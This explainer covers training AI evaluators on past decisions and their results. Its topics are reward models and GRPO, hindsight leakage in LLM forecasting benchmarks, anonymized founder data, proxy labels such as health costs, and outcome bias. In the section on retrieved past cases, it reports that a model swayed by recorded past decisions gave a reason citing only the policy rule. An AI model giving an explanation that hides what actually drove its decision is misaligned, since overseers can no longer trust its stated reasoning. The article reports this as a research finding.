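# Training AI Evaluators on Past Decisions and Their Outcomes

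## What it means to train an evaluator on outcomes

An outcome-trained evaluator is a model that learns from records of past decisions and their results to score or rank new options before anyone knows how they will turn out. Credit scoring is a familiar example. A bank fits a formula to its old loans, good and bad, and applies it to new applicants. In 2026, several research groups tried the same idea with large language models, which can read a whole manuscript or research proposal, whereas a credit formula takes a few dozen numbers.

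Much work can be checked without an evaluator trained on outcomes. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and code often comes with tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train language models, gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, which a test checks by running it on the input 10 and looking for 55. No comparable test exists for decisions about which research to fund, which medical advice to follow or, in much of AI safety, which precaution to rely on. People making these decisions would like *ex ante verification*, a check at the time of the decision that it is a good one, but the evidence needed for that check does not exist yet.

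The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI system on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it gives a graded score rather than just a pass or fail. As an example of a slow check, Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. He also observes that preparation can make checking easier, as when an answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem. Old decisions with known results are a kind of answer key, but the evaluator has to apply what it learned from them to new questions that have no key.

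### The funder's file

An imaginary research funder received 1,000 proposals some years ago and funded 400 of them. It counts a project as a success if other people came to use one of its results, such as a method that other laboratories adopted or a dataset they built on, which can take years. The committee interviewed the applicants before deciding, but nobody kept a record of the interviews. The funder now wants a model to help with next year's proposals.

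For each old proposal it can assemble a decision record with three parts:

- the features x, which are what the funder knew at the time of the decision, t (the text, the budget, the applicants' publications up to then, the reviewers' scores);
- the decision a, here "fund" or "decline";
- the outcome y, which the funder observed at a later time s, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

When y is the training target, it is called an outcome label, and the time from t to s is called the label delay. The evaluator is a function f(x, a) that estimates y. For instance, it might estimate the probability that a proposal would succeed if funded.

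*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to forecast news events and keeps the two dates apart by splitting the job between two roles. The predictor is given only text from time t or earlier. The resolver, a separate model that stays fixed during training, uses later sources to determine what happened, without access to the forecasts. For the funder, the resolver is whoever checks years later whether anyone used the results.

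The committee knew what applicants said in their interviews, so in principle the interviews belong in x, but the file does not contain them. A model that learns from the file therefore has no access to this unrecorded information. The interviews influenced the decisions and probably help predict the outcomes too, since an applicant who could not explain the method was probably less likely to succeed.

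### Approval, decision or result

The funder could train its evaluator on any of three targets. They are easy to confuse because each becomes a column of labels next to the proposals.

| Training target | Label in the funder's file | When the label exists | Proposals with a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval | Reviewers' average score | Before the decision | 1,000 |
| The decision people made | Fund or decline | At the decision | 1,000 |
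| The later result | Whether others came to use the work | Years afterwards | 400 at most |

Approval and decisions are available immediately for every proposal. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that decisions are also a good training target in their own right. They trained models to read a short pitch for a social-science study, without its methods, results or authors' names, and predict which of four prestige tiers its journal belonged to. They point out that individual reviewers agree with one another at barely above chance, while a field's journals combine thousands of these noisy judgements over decades and sort work fairly consistently. They object to citations as a target because citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't visible to editors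 when they decide.

In management research, Gong and colleagues' best model named the right tier for 59.2% of pitches. Random guessing would get 25%, and the majority vote of a panel of journal editors and editorial board members got 41.6%. The right tier was the one where the paper was published, so the model beat the panel at predicting which tier of journal would publish a paper. The test can't show whether the journals chose well, and Gong and colleagues treat the tier only as a proxy for quality.

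Of the three targets, only the later result can show that the committee was wrong. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared targets on machine-learning papers, where reviewers' ratings, acceptance decisions and later citation counts are all available. A small language model was first trained on 16,861 papers to write reviews and reproduce the reviewers' average rating, then trained further on accepted papers with citations as the target. The test set was 2,365 papers that a venue had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, the human ratings had a rank correlation with citations of 0.492 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The model trained only on ratings reached 0.681, and the model with the extra citation training reached 0.776.

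Some of that advantage comes from the choice of test papers. The 1,000 were picked by their eventual citations, which no editor can know when judging a paper, and on all 2,365 papers the citation-trained model's figure drops to 0.612. For the 218 papers that first became public after June 2024, the underlying model's training cutoff, the correlations were 0.392 for the reviewers, 0.601 for the model trained on ratings and 0.651 for the model trained on citations. These numbers are rough because the papers had had less time to gather citations. On these papers, most of the improvement over the reviewers came from training on ratings, and switching to citations added 0.05. A model that imitates reviewers can apparently do better than they do, perhaps because it averages out individual reviewers' quirks.

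Outcomes are easier to measure for rejected papers than for declined proposals. Researchers submit rejected papers elsewhere, and the papers can collect citations whatever the first venue decided, while a proposal that isn't funded often produces nothing to count. Even for papers, coverage is partial, at 2,365 of the 10,253 rejected papers in the dataset.

In real files, it may be unclear which of the targets a label records. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) discusses insurance companies that sort incoming claims into routine claims and claims for specialist review. A historical label for the "correct" choice may record one expert's opinion, local practice at the time, or how the claim ended. The outcome reflects both the quality of the decision and luck, because a claim that looked routine on all the evidence can still turn expensive.

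### How a model learns from a score

Developers of language models already train evaluators as a matter of course, under the name of reward models. A reward model is an evaluator whose scores serve to train another model. In the usual recipe, as Lambert sets it out, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r₁ and r₂, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference into a probability that a person prefers answer 1:

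P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The developer then has a second model, the policy, write new answers, and adjusts it towards answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it optimizes for human approval.

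Where a program can check the work, developers can drop the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy receives a reward of 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. In one of Lambert's examples, the question is the sum of the primes below 20, and a script extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method does not simply carry over to work whose quality nobody can check directly, which is why reward models, or language models acting as judges, still score such work.

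Turtel and colleagues argue that such judges add no new facts, because they look at the same information the predictor had, and that they can pass on their own biases. An outcome provides new information because it comes after the decision. The researchers therefore keep the verifiable-reward method but check predictions against what happened. The model states a probability, and once the event has resolved, a scoring rule that favours honest probabilities sets the reward.

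The step from rewards to learning usually runs through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The problem it addresses is that a reward means little without something to compare it with, since a score of 8 may be poor on an easy question and excellent on a hard one. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what reward to expect. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and takes the group's average reward as the standard of comparison. Each answer gets an advantage:

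advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each step keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

For example, Rasool and colleagues set a paper's target rating at its citation count divided by five, capped at 10. The model's reward is 10, minus 1.8 for every point by which its rating misses the target, plus a bonus of 4 if it gives a rating of at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. Suppose a paper has 30 citations, so its target is 6, and the model reviews it four times, with ratings of 4, 5, 6 and 8. The rewards are 6.4, 8.2, 10 and 6.4, with a mean of 7.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.49. The review that gave a 6 gets an advantage of about +1.5, the one that gave a 5 gets +0.3, and the other two get −0.9 each. Training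 then shifts the model towards the kind of review that led to the 6. If all four ratings had been the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this paper.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the paper got 30 citations, so the model shifts in the same way even if they were due to a fashion in the field or a well-known co-author.

An evaluator trained on outcomes can serve as a reward model for training another model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a judge that picks which of two papers from the same field and period drew more citations. It then used the judge's verdicts as the reward for training a second model, which proposes research ideas. The imaginary funder would use its evaluator only to rank proposals that people wrote.

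### The result under the other decision

Even a complete file, with a label for every project, would not show what would have happened under the opposite decision. Statisticians describe this gap with potential outcomes, where Y(a) is the result that would follow if the funder took decision a. Each proposal has two potential outcomes, Y(fund) and Y(decline), and the committee's choice determines which one occurs. Nobody ever observes the other, called the counterfactual outcome, because a funder cannot both fund and decline the same proposal.

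Suppose two funded projects succeeded. One team had another grant waiting and would have got the same result without this funder, so for its proposal Y(fund) and Y(decline) are both 1. The other team would have disbanded, so its Y(fund) is 1 and its Y(decline) is 0. The file has the same entry for both, "fund" and 1, so the labels give an evaluator trained on it no reason to score them differently. The evaluator learns to estimate Y(fund), which is whether a proposal succeeds if funded. A funder that wants to know where its money makes a difference needs Y(fund) − Y(decline), which no row of the file contains. For the 600 declined proposals, the file contains neither value. Y(fund) never occurred, and the funder did not follow the applicants to find out Y(decline).

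The file therefore has three gaps. First, labels come late, so the most recent proposals, which most resemble the ones now awaiting a decision, have no outcome yet. Second, labels exist only for the 400 projects the committee funded, which it chose partly based on interviews that are not in the file. Third, the file does not show what the opposite decision would have led to for any of the 1,000 proposals.

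## Reconstructing what was known when the decision was made

Before the funder can train an evaluator, it has to rebuild each decision record as it stood on the day of the vote. Copying old files isn't enough, because much of the material now available about a 2019 proposal contains information from later years, even when it has an earlier date.

Suppose the committee voted on 14 March 2019 to fund a new method for analysing microscope images. The funder can turn that decision into a training example in four steps.

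1. Fix a cutoff date. The day before the vote is safe, whereas the minutes of the meeting already contain the decision.
2. Keep only documents dated before the cutoff, in the version that existed then. The applicants' publication list has to stop in March 2019, and so do the citation counts of the papers on it.
3. State the decision and its options in words the committee could have used, such as "fund for three years at the requested budget, or decline". Describing the project by the name of the software it later became would give the result away.
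4. Have a separate process, like Turtel and colleagues' resolver, look up the result by a rule fixed in advance, such as whether another laboratory had used the method by March 2024.

Leakage is information about the outcome that reaches the model through its input or its earlier training. It lets the evaluator earn reward during training by using clues that won't exist for new proposals, and it makes the evaluator look better in testing than it is.

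Even slight leakage distorts a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaky forecast as a mixture:

leaky forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The Brier score measures error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0). Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome gives a project a 40% chance and it succeeds, for a Brier score of 0.36. If leaked knowledge of the outcome gets a weight of w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09, which removes three quarters of the error. In general, leakage removes a share w(2 − w) of the error. It matters most for surprising outcomes, since a forecast that was nearly right has little error to remove. This is a problem for funders, because surprising successes are the ones they would most like an evaluator to find.

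### What the language model already remembers

If the funder starts from a current language model, the model's training text may well include papers and press coverage that came out of the funded projects. Telling the model to ignore everything after the cutoff may not solve this. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested such an instruction on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 share index on some past dates. They told it to use nothing from after 2010 and to forecast whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time, though there were few such quarters.

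*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The models did much better on questions whose answers predated their training cutoffs than on later ones. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap.

Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't reliably expose the problem either. Reasoning models made no explicit reference to later events 98.8% of the time, yet their gap in Brier score was larger than other models' (0.097 against 0.067).

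Results that depend on recall do not carry over to real use. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of US inflation from ChatGPT in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale. When researchers instead prompt such models to forecast from a past date, the forecasts look about as good as those from standard methods.

Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in a model's training data to measure how their effect grows with exposure. They trained two copies of the model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but deleted the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. On the hardest fifth of the questions, 64 documents improved it by 0.128. A project whose outcome appeared in one press release is therefore a smaller problem than one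 whose outcome was widely reported.

### Documents that changed after their date

An evaluator that searches the web for background can find the answer, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google searches on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with results limited to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one of the roughly 100 pages retrieved contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

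A language model then used the pages to forecast the answers to 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, it was 0.108. The same model had graded the pages for leakage, so the grading and forecasting may share mistakes, but its grades agreed reasonably well with human ones.

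Later information leaked in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article revealed nothing later, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of US–Iran conflict running to 2025 listed no war, which almost settled the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

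Some leakage comes from the search engine's ranking and would remain even if every page really predated the cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, though the two became strongly associated only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology. The paper suggests using older or simpler search methods, though these may find much worse material.

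Databases can also overwrite old information with new. In 2002 the energy company Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A funder's grants database may show an applicant's current job instead of the one they held when they applied.

Summaries written after the fact can also leak later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues distinguish extracting a fact, such as a company's name, from tasks that involve judgement. A 2007 article about housing might have counted as optimistic at the time, but a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may label it negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. By that test, the funder can safely have a current model copy the budget from an old proposal, but not list the proposal's main risks.

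### Questions chosen because of their answers

The choice of cases can reveal their outcomes. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and includes only resolved questions can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and at least 10% in another.

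Questions written from news reports are worse, since news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged over 90% of that dataset to be too specific in this way, and even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right. Questions that people would have asked beforehand can also be missing. When a company closes, it drops out of the news, so nobody writes a question about its next quarterly revenue, which would be zero.

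Their remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The funder has an advantage because its list of proposals existed before the results did. But it can still bias the data if it records successes as soon as they happen and failures only after five years. Every labelled project less than five years old would then be a success, and the evaluator could learn to favour proposals that look recent.

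### Testing only on later events

The best way to keep a model from relying on its memory of outcomes is to use events from after its training data ends, but the cutoff dates developers state may be inaccurate. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. The model may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead, because its weights normally don't change after release.

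Zhang and Stadie show that a common check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have recalled the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. The likely reason is that a model has more background on the months just before its training ended, and that background goes out of date. The same effect may also account for part of the gap Li and colleagues measured.

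Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate recency, leakage and skill. Outside information can come from a model's cutoff, where background knowledge should fade gradually but recall of outcomes stops abruptly, or from a second model known to be free of leakage. Using such information, they found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious. However, GPT-5.5's performance dropped suddenly by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which is consistent with leakage before that date. Their tests could miss leaks smaller than roughly 0.05.

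### Frozen copies of the web: Bench to the Future 2

Web pages may change, so the funder could save them in advance. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, did this for the benchmark introduced in *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025). When the company writes a question, it has AI agents gather thousands of web pages about the topic. Agents that forecast the answer later can search only those pages.

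*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions after the team removed 82 with unclear wording, uncertain answers or timing problems. The questions were originally asked in October 2025 and resolved by December. Each comes with an average of about 10,100 saved pages. The team tested agents that did their own research in the saved pages, then gave the same models identical research summaries and no search tool.

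| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus came first when it could search, but Gemini came first when all the models had the same evidence, which is closer to the situation of an evaluator that reads a fixed proposal file. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several techniques, scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions.

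One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a national strike of at least seven days. Opus estimated a 72% chance, relying heavily on the union president's threats, while FutureSearch's system estimated 30% because negotiations were progressing. The union reached an agreement with the government, and no such strike took place. Because the pages are frozen, researchers can rerun such a forecast and check whether the model repeats the mistake.

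FutureSearch says its search tool runs a live search, drops any page it hasn't saved, and returns the saved text of the rest. This prevents later edits to those pages from leaking information, but the ranking still comes from a live search, so the "wuhan" problem remains. *FutureSim* (2026) avoids live search by giving agents an archive of 7.36 million news articles, released as the simulated date advances. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that frozen collections keep agents from exploring the web as they would in real use.

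A frozen benchmark also becomes unusable for newer models once their training data covers the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, showed leakage on the October 2025 questions, so Liptay and colleagues excluded it. On the 2,386 questions from April and May 2026 in FutureSearch's third edition, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, the best of any single model, but its training data runs to May 2026. It failed all five test questions about notable events of that month, and its lead was no larger on questions close to its cutoff. FutureSearch found no sign of leakage, but could not rule out that the model benefited from more recent background knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues caution that a failed recall test shows only that one prompt did not elicit the information.

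### Removing names: VCBench

If the funder can't stop a model from recalling a project, it can try to make the project unrecognizable. This is difficult with detailed text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. The model still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and it also identified the quarter and the year.

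*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) made a more thorough attempt with 9,000 profiles of start-up founders, mostly in the US. Each profile contains only career information from before the company began. A founder counts as successful if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange at a value of over $500 million, or raised over $500 million in funding. A founder counts as a failure if the company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start but had no such sale or listing, and no substantial further funding, within eight years. The dataset includes 810 successes, or 9%, compared with about 1.9% among actual start-ups at this stage, because the higher share makes tests more stable.

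Chen and colleagues removed names, employers, places and dates, replaced exact job dates with ranges such as "2–3 years", and merged industries into 61 groups. They kept each university's world ranking as a sign of prestige. They then asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. Without web access, DeepSeek-R1 identified 17.2% from the original records and 1.3% from the anonymized ones. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77.0% from the original records and still identified 15.1% from the anonymized ones.

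On the anonymized profiles, 29.1% of the founders GPT-4o picked were successful, and its picks included 16.2% of all the successful founders. GPT-4o scored highest of nine models on F₀.₅, which combines these two percentages and gives more weight to the first. Of the founders DeepSeek-V3 picked, 59.1% were successful, but its picks included only 3.0% of all the successful founders.

GPT-4o's picks succeeded at 3.2 times the dataset's average rate. Leading venture capital firms' picks succeed 5.6% of the time, which is 2.9 times the real-world rate. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these multiples directly because investors also have to compete for deals. If GPT-4o picked the same shares of successful and unsuccessful founders from a population where only 1.9% succeed, about 7% of its picks would succeed.

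Anonymizing also lowered the scores. GPT-4o's F₀.₅ was 36.4% with only the founder's name hidden and 25.1% on the anonymized profiles. For OpenAI's o3, the scores were 39.6% and 20.9%. Chen and colleagues suspect that most of the difference came from models recognizing founders, but some could have come from lost information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested for such a loss in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, using earnings calls from after the model's training cutoff so that it couldn't have memorized the results. The model still predicted credit-rating downgrades better from the original transcripts than from anonymized ones. They point out that a plan to lay off 10,000 people means something different at a failing retailer than at a profitable technology company, and masking makes the two look identical.

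Founder profiles may not contain enough information to predict success well. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) ran more than 120 experiments with features such as previous company sales, education and seniority. The final model reached an F₀.₅ of 28.1% on 4,500 held-back profiles. On a smaller validation set it scored 30.3%, compared with 28.9% for picking every founder who had already sold a company or taken one public. But 84% of successful founders had done neither, and the features tested did not distinguish them from founders who failed.

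Ihlamur concludes that this is the limit of the dataset. That seems too strong, because the same paper lists 36.6% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Still, the profiles contain nothing about the business idea, the rest of the team or the state of the market.

### Splitting training and test data by date

If cases are split at random between training and test sets, the same later events can affect outcomes in both. If the 2020 pandemic helped most 2019 projects on remote diagnosis, an evaluator trained on half of them would do well on the other half without being any better at judging proposals. Every test decision should therefore come later than every training decision.

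That still isn't enough when outcomes are slow, because the training labels also contain later information. If results take five years and the test decisions date from 2019, only decisions from about 2014 or earlier had labels by then. Training on later decisions would give the evaluator information the funder could not have had in 2019.

Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem with training a model on events one after another. A model that has already learned who won an election can easily answer a question about who won the primaries before it. Sorting the events by date prevents this, but the model then always knows what happened just before each question, so it practices only short-range forecasts.

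### Old archives and models trained on old text

These defences work worst for archives like the funder's. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* estimates that current models can be tested on events from the last few months, but that testing on events from a year or more ago requires a much weaker model from the previous generation. Web searches with older cutoff dates also leak more later information. El Lahib and colleagues found such leaks on 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 cutoffs, compared with 27% for 2025 cutoffs.

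Long delays between decision and result make this worse. The decision, as well as the result, has to come after the model's cutoff, because otherwise the model may have seen the project's early papers or news of its troubles. If a model's data ends in May 2026 and projects take five years, the first completely clean example would arrive in mid-2031, when the funder would probably want to use a newer model.

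Another approach is to train a model only on text from before the decision. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, built twelve such models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler had saved them, which guarantees that the text existed by then. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions were harder to keep free of later knowledge, because people or recent models usually write them. Yan and colleagues had a current model turn old documents into questions and answers using only words from the document and a fixed list of connecting words, then checked the result with a script.

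The models rated 61,290 headlines about companies as good or bad news for the share price. With models that had no data from the headline's year or later, a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a 0.283 percentage point higher return the next day. Using the 2024 model for every year raised this to 0.330, so most of the signal did not depend on hindsight.

These models have only 1.3 billion parameters. They score about 23% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four answer choices per question. That is no better than guessing, so they are poorly suited to judging research proposals. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports date-limited models with 4 billion parameters whose language comprehension approaches that of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, but those two models are far weaker than current leading models.

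Other researchers use much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on text up to that year. The paper also mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", a phrase left over from scanning. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of its date-limited models as a lower bound on what can be predicted without hindsight, since a stronger model with the same cutoff might do better.

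## Choosing which outcome counts and separating it from luck

Once the funder has rebuilt its old files, it still has to decide what counts as a good result. So far it has measured adoption by other people, which is easy to count, but it presumably wants research that improves what people know or can do. A careful study showing that a popular method doesn't work could save other laboratories years, yet under the funder's rule it would probably count as a failure.

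*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this gap a proxy-construct mismatch. For example, a school that wants academic success may measure graduation, and a hospital that wants good care may measure how many patients come back.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

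The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons such as poor access to transport, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. In a simulation, they replaced healthier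 White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so testing the software only against its cost label would not have revealed the problem, and more accurate cost forecasts would not have fixed it.

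Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
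| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identify expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but corrected little of this disparity. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. When the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

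The funder's label could go wrong in a similar way. A good method in a small field has fewer possible users than an equally good one in a large field, so an evaluator that predicts adoption accurately will underrate work in small fields. To test for this, the funder needs a second measure, such as independent experts' assessments of finished projects. It can then check whether projects with the same evaluator score do equally well on that measure in small and large fields.

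*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) recommends comparing a model's scores with several reasonable outcomes and with something the model should not be predicting, such as race or gender. For the funder, that could be the applicant's fame. If the scores track fame better than they track any measure of success, the evaluator has probably learned the wrong thing. Labels can be checked with little data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the AEquity method compared the three health labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

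### Copying old decisions

An evaluator trained on past decisions will tend to repeat them. Even without that training, a language model may do the same if the funder shows it similar old proposals with the committee's decision on each.

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the recorded decisions on past cases sway a model. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and selected 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. They then showed the model each request alongside three nearly identical past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from deny to approve raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points.

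One refund request concerned a rented flat where the hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covered advertised amenities that don't function but excluded minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund three times out of six. When shown three weaker past claims marked "deny", it never approved. When the same claims were marked "approve", it approved every time, and in the reason Yao and colleagues print, it cited the rule about amenities without mentioning the past cases.

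They ran the same test on six other models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, which differed from the request only on the rule that made it a close call.

| Model | Change in approvals, first set (points) | Change in approvals, second set (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 |
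| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded decisions. The results for Opus and Terra are too close to zero to show an effect, while Sol moved away from the recorded decisions in the second set. Individual cases can still change when the average is near zero. In the second set, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

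Instructions only partly reduced the effect. It fell from 39.0 points to 21.8 when Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria. It fell only to 29.1 when they told DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions at all.

The past cases still affected approvals even after their decisions were deleted. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests next to strong unlabelled cases than next to weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. This may be because a request looks worse beside a stronger one.

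The experiment used close calls, chosen because DeepSeek wavered on them, though these are also the cases where a committee would most want help. The decisions were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model learns from such labels in training. Old scores can have a similar effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores left in a language model's context influence its later judgements, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced this in the case tested. The funder could keep old decisions and reviewers' scores out of the evaluator's input, but it would lose whatever the reviewers had noticed.

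### Good decisions that end badly

An outcome label partly reflects luck, even when it matches the goal. People tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, which psychologists call outcome bias.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 in the version where the operation succeeded and −0.05 in the version where the man died, although the physician had the same information in both.

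Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether a decision's outcome should count in its rating. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the bias also appeared among the 44 who said it shouldn't.

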